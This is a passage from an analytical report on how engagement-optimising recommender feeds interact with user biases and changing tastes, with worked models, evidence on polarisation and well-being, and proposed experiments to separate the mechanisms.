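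*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports that, in an experiment on an imitation of the site, an answer's position raised its chance of being chosen by up to 30 per cent compared with a random order, and that mental load contributed much of the increase. This is good evidence that overloaded people rely on the order of a list. But the site sets that order, so the finding doesn't show that any particular kind of content has an advantage. The Stack Exchange study also didn't measure how quickly people chose or what they felt.

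A quick response may not be impulsive. Someone may press "like" on a song instantly because she loves it and the choice is easy. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) re-examined two sets of choice experiments. It found no evidence that one type of choice was consistently faster than the other after controlling for how strongly people preferred one option. This is a problem for using speed as evidence of intuition, but not necessarily for the two-system theory. A commentary on that paper, *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), describes intuitive processes as those that a stimulus triggers automatically, and deliberate processes as those that use working memory.

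Experiments that hurry people have had mixed results:

- In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, hurried people were more influenced by whether a choice was described in terms of gains or losses.
- *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a study in which time pressure made people less biased towards immediate rewards, the opposite of what a two-system theory would predict.
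- *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes an experiment that gave people between two and eight seconds to look at three options. With less time, their choices were spread more evenly across the three, which would make them harder to predict.

A feed that ranks by expected engagement also doesn't favour posts just because responses to them are predictable. If nobody ever clicks on a post, the response to it is perfectly predictable, but the feed would never show it. Predictability helps a post only if it lets the system find the people who will respond.

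Suppose users click on angry posts 20 per cent of the time on average, and on thoughtful posts just as often. The system can identify which half of its users click on angry posts 35 per cent of the time and which half click 5 per cent of the time. Users differ just as much in their response to thoughtful posts, but the system can't identify which users are more likely to click, so it predicts 20 per cent for everyone. It will then show angry posts to half its users, including those who would have been just as likely to click on a thoughtful one. This version of Lerman's argument works only if angry reactions are easier to predict in this way, which the Stack Exchange study didn't test.

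She could also rely on the weaker claim that people react more often to provocative posts. The audit of Twitter's feed found more anger in the ranked version, which is consistent with that claim but does not show that impulses are more predictable.

### When does the loop amplify a bias?

*Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020), which Lerman also co-wrote, shows that a bias and a feedback loop aren't enough to produce amplification. The researchers recruited about 1,800 people for tasks such as estimating the number of dots in a picture. A third of them wrote down their own estimates. The rest chose between two answers, and picked the top one 52 per cent of the time when it had no label and 59 per cent of the time when it was labelled the more popular one.

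The researchers' model gives

chance of choosing the top answer = *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)[*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*]

where *r* is the share of people who guess at random. Among the rest, *p* is the share who take the top answer whatever it is, and *s* is the chance that someone who judges on merit picks it. The popularity label raised *p* from 0.05 to 0.21.

Suppose nobody guesses at random, *p* is 0.2, and 60 per cent of people who judge on merit would pick the better answer. If the worse answer happens to be on top, the better one gets only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of new votes, so a ranking by votes tends to leave it in second place. If 70 per cent would pick it on merit, it gets 56 per cent and eventually moves up. The dividing line is

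critical share = 1/(2(1 − *p*))

or 62.5 per cent when *p* is 0.2. Below this line, an early lead can decide the order, and in simulations the problem remained after 20,000 votes. Above it, the better answer wins in the end. This may explain why the best and worst MusicLab songs usually ended up in roughly the right place, which Lerman leaves out when she says that quality poorly predicted popularity.

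A platform that knows *p* can correct the ranking. In the first example, the worse answer gets 52 per cent of the votes while it is on top. Twenty of those percentage points come from people who would have chosen anything in that position. The other 32 come from the 80 per cent of people who judged on merit. Only 32/80 = 40 per cent of that group preferred the worse answer, so the platform can move the other answer to the top.

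People are still biased and their votes still affect the ranking, but the early lead no longer lasts. In the researchers' simulations, this method did at least as well as ranking by popularity, and moderate errors in *p* and *r* did little harm. It could fail if those errors were large or if the model of how people choose were wrong. So whether a loop amplifies a bias depends on the algorithm, as it did in the earlier simulations where some loops removed errors.

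### How far does the evidence on harm go?

On polarisation, the evidence is better for the separate links in Lerman's chain than for the whole chain. Ranked feeds can contain more anger, and people who get likes for outrage express slightly more outrage. But experiments that changed people's feeds found small or undetectable effects on how they felt about the other party. William Brady, a social psychologist who also believes that algorithms distort social life, wrote in *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other, research shows* (The Conversation) that whether this leads to polarisation offline was "hotly contested" among researchers.

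Lerman points out that fact-checking and contact with the other side have had weak or short-lived effects, and argues that researchers should change the system instead. But the system changes researchers have tested so far also had small effects, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer her explanation to the alternatives.

The evidence on mental health is weaker still. Lerman cites analyses that link heavier use of digital platforms to worse mental health, but acknowledges that the causes are disputed. Unhappy teenagers may use their phones more, which would produce the same link. Digital use also covers much more than ranked feeds. In a survey she cites, American teenagers spent about eight hours a day on screen media, only an hour and a half of it on social media. Heavy use could also harm teenagers by cutting into their sleep, regardless of how posts were ranked.

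The short-form video study mentioned earlier, which found more extreme dieting content in the feeds of people with eating disorders, fits her theory more closely. But a system responding to an interest they already had would produce the same feeds, so the study doesn't show that the videos made anyone ill. Researchers could test this by giving similar teenagers either a ranked or an unranked feed for the same amount of time each day.

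Her theory also depends on distress keeping people engaged. If a girl closed the app when pictures made her feel bad about her body, the algorithm would tend to show her fewer of them. For some users, the loop may therefore reduce the harm.

### What can a diagram predict?

Lerman's diagram shows what influences what, but she gives no equations for how strong the influences are or how quickly they act. Suppose a feed contains one percentage point more angry posts than its users would want on reflection. After 20 trips round the loop, this excess grows to 6.7 points if each trip multiplies it by 1.1, but shrinks to about 0.1 if each trip multiplies it by 0.9. The same arrows fit both cases, so a platform can't use the diagram to work out whether it has a growing problem, how large the problem will become, or how much of a country's polarisation is due to feeds.

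The theory does make some qualitative predictions. Neither collecting more of the same behavioural data nor publishing the ranking formula should close the gap between engagement and welfare. Since Lerman traces polarisation and adolescent distress to the same cause, both should decrease if a platform stopped rewarding impulsive reactions.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a small fall in polarisation but no change in well-being. This is only weak evidence against a common cause for the two, because the new rankings targeted hostility and politics, not idealised bodies.

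Adding equations would help, but equations alone wouldn't show that the theory was right. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026) notes that many combinations of settings in a simulated economy can reproduce the same pattern. A model of polarisation could likewise match the historical trend for the wrong reasons.

### Limits or extra terms?

Lerman argues that a platform can't protect stable preferences or diversity of information by adding them as terms to an objective that maximises engagement, because the structure of the feedback loop causes their loss. She concludes that protecting some values requires limits on optimisation itself, through constraints on the loop's structure.

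In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues added a term to the recommender's objective that penalised changes in users' tastes. The system then recommended items that suited users' original tastes much better. Although the users were simulated, the result shows that extra terms can work in principle.

Extra terms can also help in practice. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on a workshop of experts from industry and universities, reports that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, and that adding measures of quality and surveys about individual items works even better. It also supports Lerman in one respect, finding that changes to ranking can affect how often people report experiences such as harassment but seldom have large effects on well-being or polarisation.

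A limit and an extra term can produce the same feed. Let *x* be the share of hostile posts, and suppose engagement is 2*x* − *x*², which rises until the whole feed is hostile. A platform that caps hostile posts at 20 per cent will choose *x* = 0.2. A platform with no cap that subtracts a penalty of 1.6*x* from engagement will also choose 0.2, because the total, 0.4*x* − *x*², is highest there.

The cap and the penalty differ when circumstances change. If an election makes hostile posts more engaging, so that engagement becomes 2.8*x* − *x*², the capped feed stays at 20 per cent while the penalised one rises to 60. A cap is therefore safer if the platform is slow to adjust its weights, or if a regulator doesn't trust it to. But a cap is less flexible, and during a real scandal some of the hostile posts may be worth reading.

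Lerman's argument is stronger when applied to the unpredictability of markets like MusicLab. Repeatability is a property of the whole market's outcome, so a platform can't score a single song for it. But the corrected ranking of answers reduced that kind of instability by interpreting votes more accurately, without a limit or an extra term.

Limits don't avoid the measurement problem either. Both the cap and the penalty require software that recognises hostile posts, and someone has to choose the 20 per cent figure. Lerman accepts that these are decisions about whose values the system should serve.

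### Learning about other people from a feed

Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues used the term "functional misalignment" before Lerman did, in *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* (2023). They used it for a mismatch between algorithms that maximise engagement and the ways people learn from one another, which normally help them cooperate. Lerman extends it to the gap between predicted behaviour and human goals in general.

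Brady and his co-authors start from people's tendency to learn from "PRIME" information, which is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional. Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by social media* explains that this tendency is most useful when such information is rare and reliable, so that a person who looks successful usually is. Because people engage with PRIME information, algorithms show more of it, which gives users a reason to produce more, including fakes. For example, someone who wants to look rich can rent a studio that resembles a private jet for $64 an hour. PRIME information becomes common and unreliable, but people continue to learn from it.

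Users can form false beliefs about other people even if they aren't impulsive and don't enjoy extreme posts. Suppose 10 per cent of the posts by another party's supporters are extreme, and a feed makes each of those three times as likely to appear as an ordinary one. Then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25 per cent of the posts a reader sees from that party will be extreme. If she treats her feed as a fair sample, she will think the party is much more extreme than it is.

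An advantage of the theory is that researchers can compare her belief with a survey of the party's supporters without deciding what is good for her. They would still need to show that such mistakes increase conflict and that the feed caused hers, since she could have got the same impression from television.

Brady and his colleagues propose telling users why they see each post. Lerman doubts that transparency is enough, because people who understand how a feed exploits their impulses still have those impulses. Both may be right about different problems. If the reader knew that the feed made an extreme post three times as likely to appear as an ordinary one, she could correct her estimate, but she might still click on extreme posts.

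The other proposal, "bounded diversification", would limit how much PRIME information people see and leave room for jokes and puppy videos. Lerman wants this kind of limit, but Brady hopes it would also suit platforms. His statement in Northwestern University's *Social media algorithms exploit how humans learn from their peers* (2023) that such changes could "theoretically maintain engagement" is a hypothesis.

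Algorithms don't have to distort social learning. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* simulates people who learn skills either from one another or from an algorithm that recommends the most valuable skill they are ready for. The simulation gives the algorithm the value of every skill, whereas a real platform has to infer value from behaviour.

### Coevolution without impulses

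Feedback loops can also cause collective harm even when nobody acts on impulse. In 2017, navigation apps directed drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, and the traffic kept residents from getting out of their driveways. Each driver may have wanted the fastest route, and each recommendation might have worked well if few others had followed it.

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a general theory of how people and algorithms keep changing each other through the feedback loop. For example, the route that a navigation app recommends today depends on travel times that its earlier recommendations helped to cause. The paper applies the same idea to social media, online shops and language models, whose output can lose variety when they train on machine-written text.

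On social media, researchers distinguish a feedback loop in which people respond to recommended posts from one in which they follow recommended accounts. The experiment with X's ranked feed shows why the distinction matters, since people who follow new accounts may keep seeing those accounts' posts after the ranking stops.

Pedreschi and colleagues say that coevolution may amplify social problems or reduce them, and that researchers know little about the parameters that determine which. They describe a simulation of software that sends police to the districts with the most recorded crime. More police discover more crime there, so the software keeps sending them back. Giving less weight to crimes found this way can counter the loop.

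To measure such effects on real platforms, researchers would need to know what the system recommended in each round, how people responded and how the system was then retrained. Existing datasets typically record only people's choices.

Pedreschi and colleagues also argue that technology alone can't solve the problem. They adapt Marx's question about who owns the means of production to ask who owns the "means of recommendation". They call for political action to spread that ownership beyond a few large companies. Wider ownership might make platforms more open to scrutiny, but if smaller companies also ranked posts by engagement, their platforms could have the same feedback loop.

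Barlacchi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, turn part of this theory into equations in their simulations. When the simulated users choose for themselves, they score an item using its popularity, the variety of their own past choices, a bonus for rare items and some random noise. The formula leaves out whether users are glad of the choice afterwards, so the model can show that people's choices have become less varied, but not that people are worse off.

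### Comparing the accounts

None of the three broad theories is a formal model. The table compares them with the ranking and coevolution models above and three models from earlier sections: the two-system model of engagement, preference amplification, and the model of users who disguise their tastes. A "learning user" is one who adapts to the system, for example by changing what she posts or watches.

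| Account | User bias | Changing tastes | Learning algorithm | Learning user | Collective effects | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through what people post | Yes | No |
| Algorithm-mediated social learning | Yes | Mainly beliefs and posting habits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human–AI coevolution | Not required | Yes | Yes | In general terms | Yes | No |
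| Ranking by votes | Position bias | No | Updates from votes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coevolution simulation | Not separated from taste | Through updated choice rules | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-system model | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Preference amplification | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Disguised tastes | No | No | Learns once, from a trial period | Yes | Within each group of users | Yes |

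## What would a joint theory have to explain?

None of the formal models in that comparison combines a separate user bias, changing tastes and an algorithm that keeps learning. This gap matters because studying each mechanism alone and adding up the effects can give the wrong result, as the example below shows. The example is an illustration made for this report, not a published model.

### Three mechanisms and two videos

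In each round, a feed shows a user one of two kinds of video, A or B. On reflection, she values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. If she acted only on that judgement, she would click on each at a rate equal to its value. But B has lurid thumbnails, and impulse raises its click rate by 0.3, to 0.7. The algorithm is given the exact click rates and shows the kind with the higher one, so it shows only B.

She also comes to like what she sees. Each round of B closes a tenth of the gap between B's worth and 1, so its worth rises from 0.4 to 0.46, 0.514, 0.563 and then 0.606. (For simplicity, A's worth stays at 0.6.)

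Now suppose the platform replaces the thumbnails with plain titles, and the impulse disappears. If this happens after three rounds, B's click rate drops to 0.563, below A's, and the algorithm returns to A. If it happens after four, B's click rate drops only to 0.606, and the algorithm stays with B even though the impulse that led it there is gone. The table shows what happens over four rounds if one mechanism is missing.

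| | Feed in the first four rounds | B's worth afterwards | Feed once the impulse has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | B only | 0.606 | B only |
| No impulse | A only | 0.4 | A only |
| No change in taste | B only | 0.4 | A only |
| No adaptation | A and B in turn | 0.514 | A and B in turn |

The fixed feed in the last row still changes her taste, and after eight rounds she likes B more than A. But the feed doesn't adapt to the change, so she keeps seeing A half the time.

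A researcher who studied any one or two of these mechanisms alone would find no lock-in, and would not predict it by adding up their separate effects.

With different numbers, two mechanisms could be enough. A wrong first estimate of her taste could also replace the impulse, as with the listener who came to like country music that a system had recommended by mistake. But mistakes would push some users towards A and others towards B, whereas a widely shared impulse would push most of them the same way.

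Chance can lead users who start out identical to different outcomes. If the impulse has a 30 per cent chance of ending after each round, 34 per cent of users (0.7³) still have it in the fourth round and end up with B, while the rest go back to A. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a similar lock-in, in which generative AI models train on their own output and people's preferences move towards that output. It leaves open how random differences in what people see affect where they get stuck.

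### Findings that a theory should reproduce

A joint theory should reproduce what researchers have already found or proved about recommender systems, not just produce lock-in in an invented example, which is easy. Existing models explain much of what researchers have found, but each explains only part of it.

| What happens | Existing model that explains it | What that model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
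| Equal engagement hides unequal utility | Two-system model | Changing tastes, continual learning |
| Use rises, then people quit | Two-system model | How long the rise lasts |
| A loop distorts the feed while tastes stay fixed | Simulation in which rank affects choice | Changing tastes |
| A loop changes tastes | Bandit whose users are drawn to what it shows | Impulse |
| Feeds have small short-run effects on attitudes | The same bandit, with slow changes in taste | Why the changes are slow |
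| A reminder to sleep raised use | Forced exploration | Whether users were better off |
| Users respond differently to the same feed | Users whose aims differ between sessions | Changing tastes |

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed the two-system model. The next two come from Chaney and colleagues and Lankireddy and colleagues. Luo and colleagues proposed forced exploration, and Shirali proposed the model with differing aims.

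*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* quotes Mark Zuckerberg describing a case of the first finding in 2018. He said that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The model of niche enthusiasts showed that equal engagement can coincide with unequal utility even when no impulse is involved. But it is hard to explain why people would click more on things they like less unless their behaviour can differ from their judgement.

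The same paper has the best evidence on use that rises and then falls. Facebook removed some quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements, from the formula that ranked the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

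The two-system model predicts that use will rise and then fall as a feed becomes more moreish, but it doesn't predict the delay. Its user knows what a visit will be worth, so she should quit as soon as the feed stops being worthwhile, not up to two years later. Perhaps people are slow to learn that the feed is no longer worthwhile, or perhaps their interest wears out. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models the second possibility. Its basic rule is that a user visits more often when the value of what she sees exceeds a fixed rate of decay, and less often when it falls short. Under this rule alone, good recommendations would make her visits increase for ever, so the paper adds an interest that runs down with extended use. The company results can't show which explanation is right. They also don't show that anyone went "cold turkey", because average activity would also fall if everybody used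 the app slightly less.

A joint theory should treat loops with fixed tastes and loops with changing tastes as special cases. Setting the change in taste to zero in the two-video example gives a user with fixed tastes, but the algorithm still knows every click rate. It could make the mistakes that Chaney and colleagues describe only if it had to estimate those rates from the items it had shown. Chaney and colleagues' simulated users also get less from an item each time they return to it, partly so that one good item can't make a poor recommender look good, while Lankireddy and colleagues' users grow fonder of whatever they see. A joint theory would need both effects and a way to tell which is stronger for a given user and item.

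Small effects on attitudes are hard to explain because very different models can fit them. Suppose a feed closes 0.1 per cent of the remaining gap between a user's opinion and its content each day. After seven weeks it will have closed about 5 per cent of the original gap, and after a year about 31 per cent, so a short experiment could easily miss an effect that becomes large. But a feed that never changes anyone's opinion would fit the short experiments just as well. A joint theory must also include the list of accounts a user follows, which can persist as her tastes do, as the experiment on X suggests.

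A joint theory would have to allow for two explanations of the sleep reminder at once, that the feed suits users better and that it is harder to stop using.

Users differ from one another, and a single user's aims can vary between sessions, as Shirali's model allows. His model also shows that theories can be joined, at least in pairs, because it reduces to Kleinberg and colleagues' account of viewing time if the user has a fixed chance of stopping after each item.

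### What the equations must contain

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, propose a common form for theories of this kind, which they call formal interaction models. Every user has an internal state, which can include things that nobody observes, such as her tastes. The AI system has one too, such as its estimates of those tastes. For each of them,

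new state = *f*(old state, input, disturbance)

output = *g*(state, input, disturbance)

The system outputs a recommendation, which is the user's input. Her output, such as a click, is the system's next input. The disturbance covers chance and outside events.

They illustrate this with a viewer whose attention fades unless good videos restore it:

new attention = 0.5 × old attention + video quality

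watch time = video quality × attention

If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then falls to 0.5, watch time drops to 1 at once, then to 0.75 and 0.625, and eventually to 0.5. Watch time therefore falls by half immediately and by three-quarters in the long run, so a platform that measured only the immediate loss would underestimate the damage.

A joint theory of recommender systems can use this form, but it has to fill in the functions.

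**A rule for choice** turns the user's state into behaviour. In the two-video example, the click rate is worth plus impulse. After seven rounds, this sum would put B's click rate above 100 per cent, so a realistic rule would need a curve that levels off. It would also have to account for people who click to influence what the algorithm shows them.

**A rule for taste** specifies how exposure changes an item's worth to the user. The example uses the exposure rule, with a sensitivity of 0.1. The same clicks could lead to a different outcome under biased assimilation or adaptation.

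**A rule for the algorithm** specifies how the system updates its estimates and how it chooses what to show. Exploration is part of choosing what to show, so two systems that learn from data in exactly the same way can still have different effects.

**Relative speeds** can decide the outcome. Suppose the impulse ends after three rounds, but the algorithm takes one more round to respond. It shows B a fourth time, B's worth rises to 0.606, and the return to A never happens. This is compatible with Lankireddy and colleagues' result on relative speeds, because the delay changes only which of the example's two possible endings the user reaches.

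**A welfare standard** has to come from outside the formal interaction model, which describes what happens but not whether it is good. Over ten rounds, A would give the user 6 points. If she is locked into B, she gets 4 points by her original taste, a third less than from A, but about 6.1 by her taste at the time, which is slightly more. Whether the lock-in harms her therefore depends on which taste is used as the standard.

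**Parameters that data can identify** are the hardest to get. While the impulse lasts, the platform sees click rates on B of 70, 76, 81.4 and 86.3 per cent. Another user might have no impulse, start with a worth of 0.7, and close a fifth of the remaining gap to 1 each round. Her click rates would be 70, 76, 80.8 and 84.6 per cent. A large platform could detect this small difference, but to tell the two users apart it would also have to know that each user closes a constant share of the gap. If that share could grow over time, the second user could have the same click rates as the first. A similar problem arises from Biechy and colleagues' theorem about biased and unbiased users, so a joint theory probably needs data from interventions or surveys as well as from clicks.

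### How detailed should a model be?

Dean and colleagues compare models on four points: style, granularity, mathematical complexity and measurability. Style means the discipline a model borrows from, such as game theory or psychology. Granularity is how fully the model specifies each relationship, from a diagram of arrows to exact equations. A model is measurable if researchers can observe its quantities or infer them from data.

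They think different purposes need different designs. A simulator needs exact equations to run. A model for anticipating effects on society should be simple enough to show what causes those effects. A model for monitoring a real platform has to be measurable.

A joint theory has to trade these requirements off against each other. Every added mechanism makes it more complex, and every hidden quantity makes it harder to measure. A theory with a separate setting for every user could reproduce all the findings in the table without predicting anything. The two-video model is simple and exact, but it is hard to measure because worth and impulse are both hidden. Measurability should probably come first when testing whether the mechanisms act together, even if the model then explains less about each one.

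Most of the recommender models that Dean and colleagues surveyed are meant to anticipate or control harm, and few are meant to measure interactions on real platforms. But they cite two studies that show measurement is possible. A 2023 study tested a common assumption of bandit algorithms, that a user's response to an item doesn't depend on what she has already seen, and found that it failed. A field experiment on MovieLens measured how recommendations change people's beliefs about a film's quality. Dean and colleagues consider a failed test useful because it shows that a model has the wrong structure or omits something.

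Their definition excludes models in which the user's state never changes, and they give Chaney and colleagues' simulation as an example. That makes sense for a survey of how systems shape people, but a joint theory has to include such models. Without them, it couldn't explain how much of a narrow feed comes from changed tastes and how much from one-sided data.

The survey also found that models of viewers and models of creators are largely separate. Viewer models mostly follow one person's tastes over time, while creator models use game theory to predict what creators will make when they compete for recommendations. Dean and colleagues expect polarisation and addiction to depend on how the two interact. If so, Lerman's claims about whole societies would need at least one more rule, for how creators respond to what the feed rewards.

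### Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

Lerman calls for experiments that separate impulsive signals from reflective ones and for others that control the feedback loop. Running the two kinds separately would show whether each mechanism matters, and combining both manipulations in one experiment would show whether each mechanism strengthens the other.

A platform could randomly divide consenting users into four groups. The algorithms for two groups would be trained on impulsive signals, such as quick clicks, and those for the other two on answers to questions like "Was this worth your time?" Within each pair, one algorithm would keep learning and the other would be frozen. Both the frozen model and the viewing history it uses as input would have to stay fixed.

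Suppose researchers later ask all four groups about a random sample of what they watched. The table gives invented figures for the share of the sample that people say wasn't worth their time.

| | Reflective signals | Impulsive signals |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen algorithm | 20% | 26% |
| Updating algorithm, if the effects only add up | 22% | 28% |
| Updating algorithm, if they strengthen each other | 22% | 38% |

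In the second row, impulsive signals add six points and updating adds two, regardless of the other factor. Separate theories of the two mechanisms could predict this. In the third row, the two together add ten points more than the sum of their separate effects, and only a joint theory would predict that.

The reflective feeds would be feasible but imprecise. In the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions of people's answers typically correlated at about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained around 4 per cent of the variation. Inaccurate predictions could slow the feedback loop whatever signal they were based on. The researchers could check for this by adding another group and adding noise to its impulsive predictions until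 they were as inaccurate as the reflective ones.

A harder problem is that algorithms tested on the same platform usually learn from everyone's data, so each learns partly from behaviour that the other produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error in A/B tests "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They found signs of it in a test on a large recommender system that promoted recent content in only some countries. Among the countries without the change, engagement with the promoted content was higher where users had previously watched much the same content as users in the treated countries.

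Sharing data between the algorithms could hide the effect the experiment was designed to detect. If the true figures for the two updating algorithms were 22 and 38 per cent, but sharing data moved each a quarter of the way towards the other, the researchers would see 26 and 34 per cent. The difference would be 8 points instead of 16, which is only two points more than with frozen algorithms instead of ten.

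Brennan and colleagues compare three remedies. The platform can train each algorithm only on its own group's data, assign whole clusters of similar users to one algorithm so that less information crosses between groups, or divide the videos as well as the users. All three reduced the bias in simulations, but the first and third give the algorithms less data to learn from, which may hurt one more than the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) says that complete isolation is often infeasible. Brennan and colleagues also point out that a test should still measure the feedback loop between an algorithm and its own users, and suppress only the loop between rival algorithms.

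The experiment would also have to be long. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily visitors takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows smoothly, a two-week test would capture about 29 per cent of it, and a six-month test about 98 per cent. Facebook's reversal shows that effects don't always grow smoothly, so even six months may not be enough. The experiment would need many people too, because detecting whether two factors strengthen each other takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size from either factor alone.

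A second experiment could test for lock-in directly. The platform would show groups of people lurid thumbnails on a harmless topic, such as celebrity gossip, for one, two, four or eight weeks, then switch everyone to plain titles. It would also erase the algorithm's records of half the people in each group, so that the algorithm had to relearn their tastes. The accounts give different predictions of how much gossip people would see afterwards.

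| Account | Records kept | Records erased |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse only | Returns to normal | Returns to normal |
| Impulse and one-sided data | Stays high | Returns to normal |
| Impulse, learning and changed tastes | Stays high after long exposure | Rises again as the system relearns |

The different lengths of exposure matter because the two-video example predicts a threshold, below which the effects of exposure wear off and above which they last. A gradual increase in the lasting effect would count against that version of the theory, though averaging people with different thresholds could also produce a smooth curve. Habit could also look like a change in taste, so the researchers would need to ask people whether they were glad they had watched the gossip, as well as count how often they watched it.

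Neither design would capture the response of creators. To measure that, a platform could make the same ranking change for a random 5 per cent of users in some countries and for all users in others. If the mechanisms work only within individuals, the average effect on users whose feeds changed should be about the same in both groups of countries. If creators adapt to the new ranking, or if users influence one another, the effects should differ, and the difference should grow as creators learn. The comparison would need many countries or other fairly separate communities, because an election or a scandal in one could easily have a larger effect than the ranking change.
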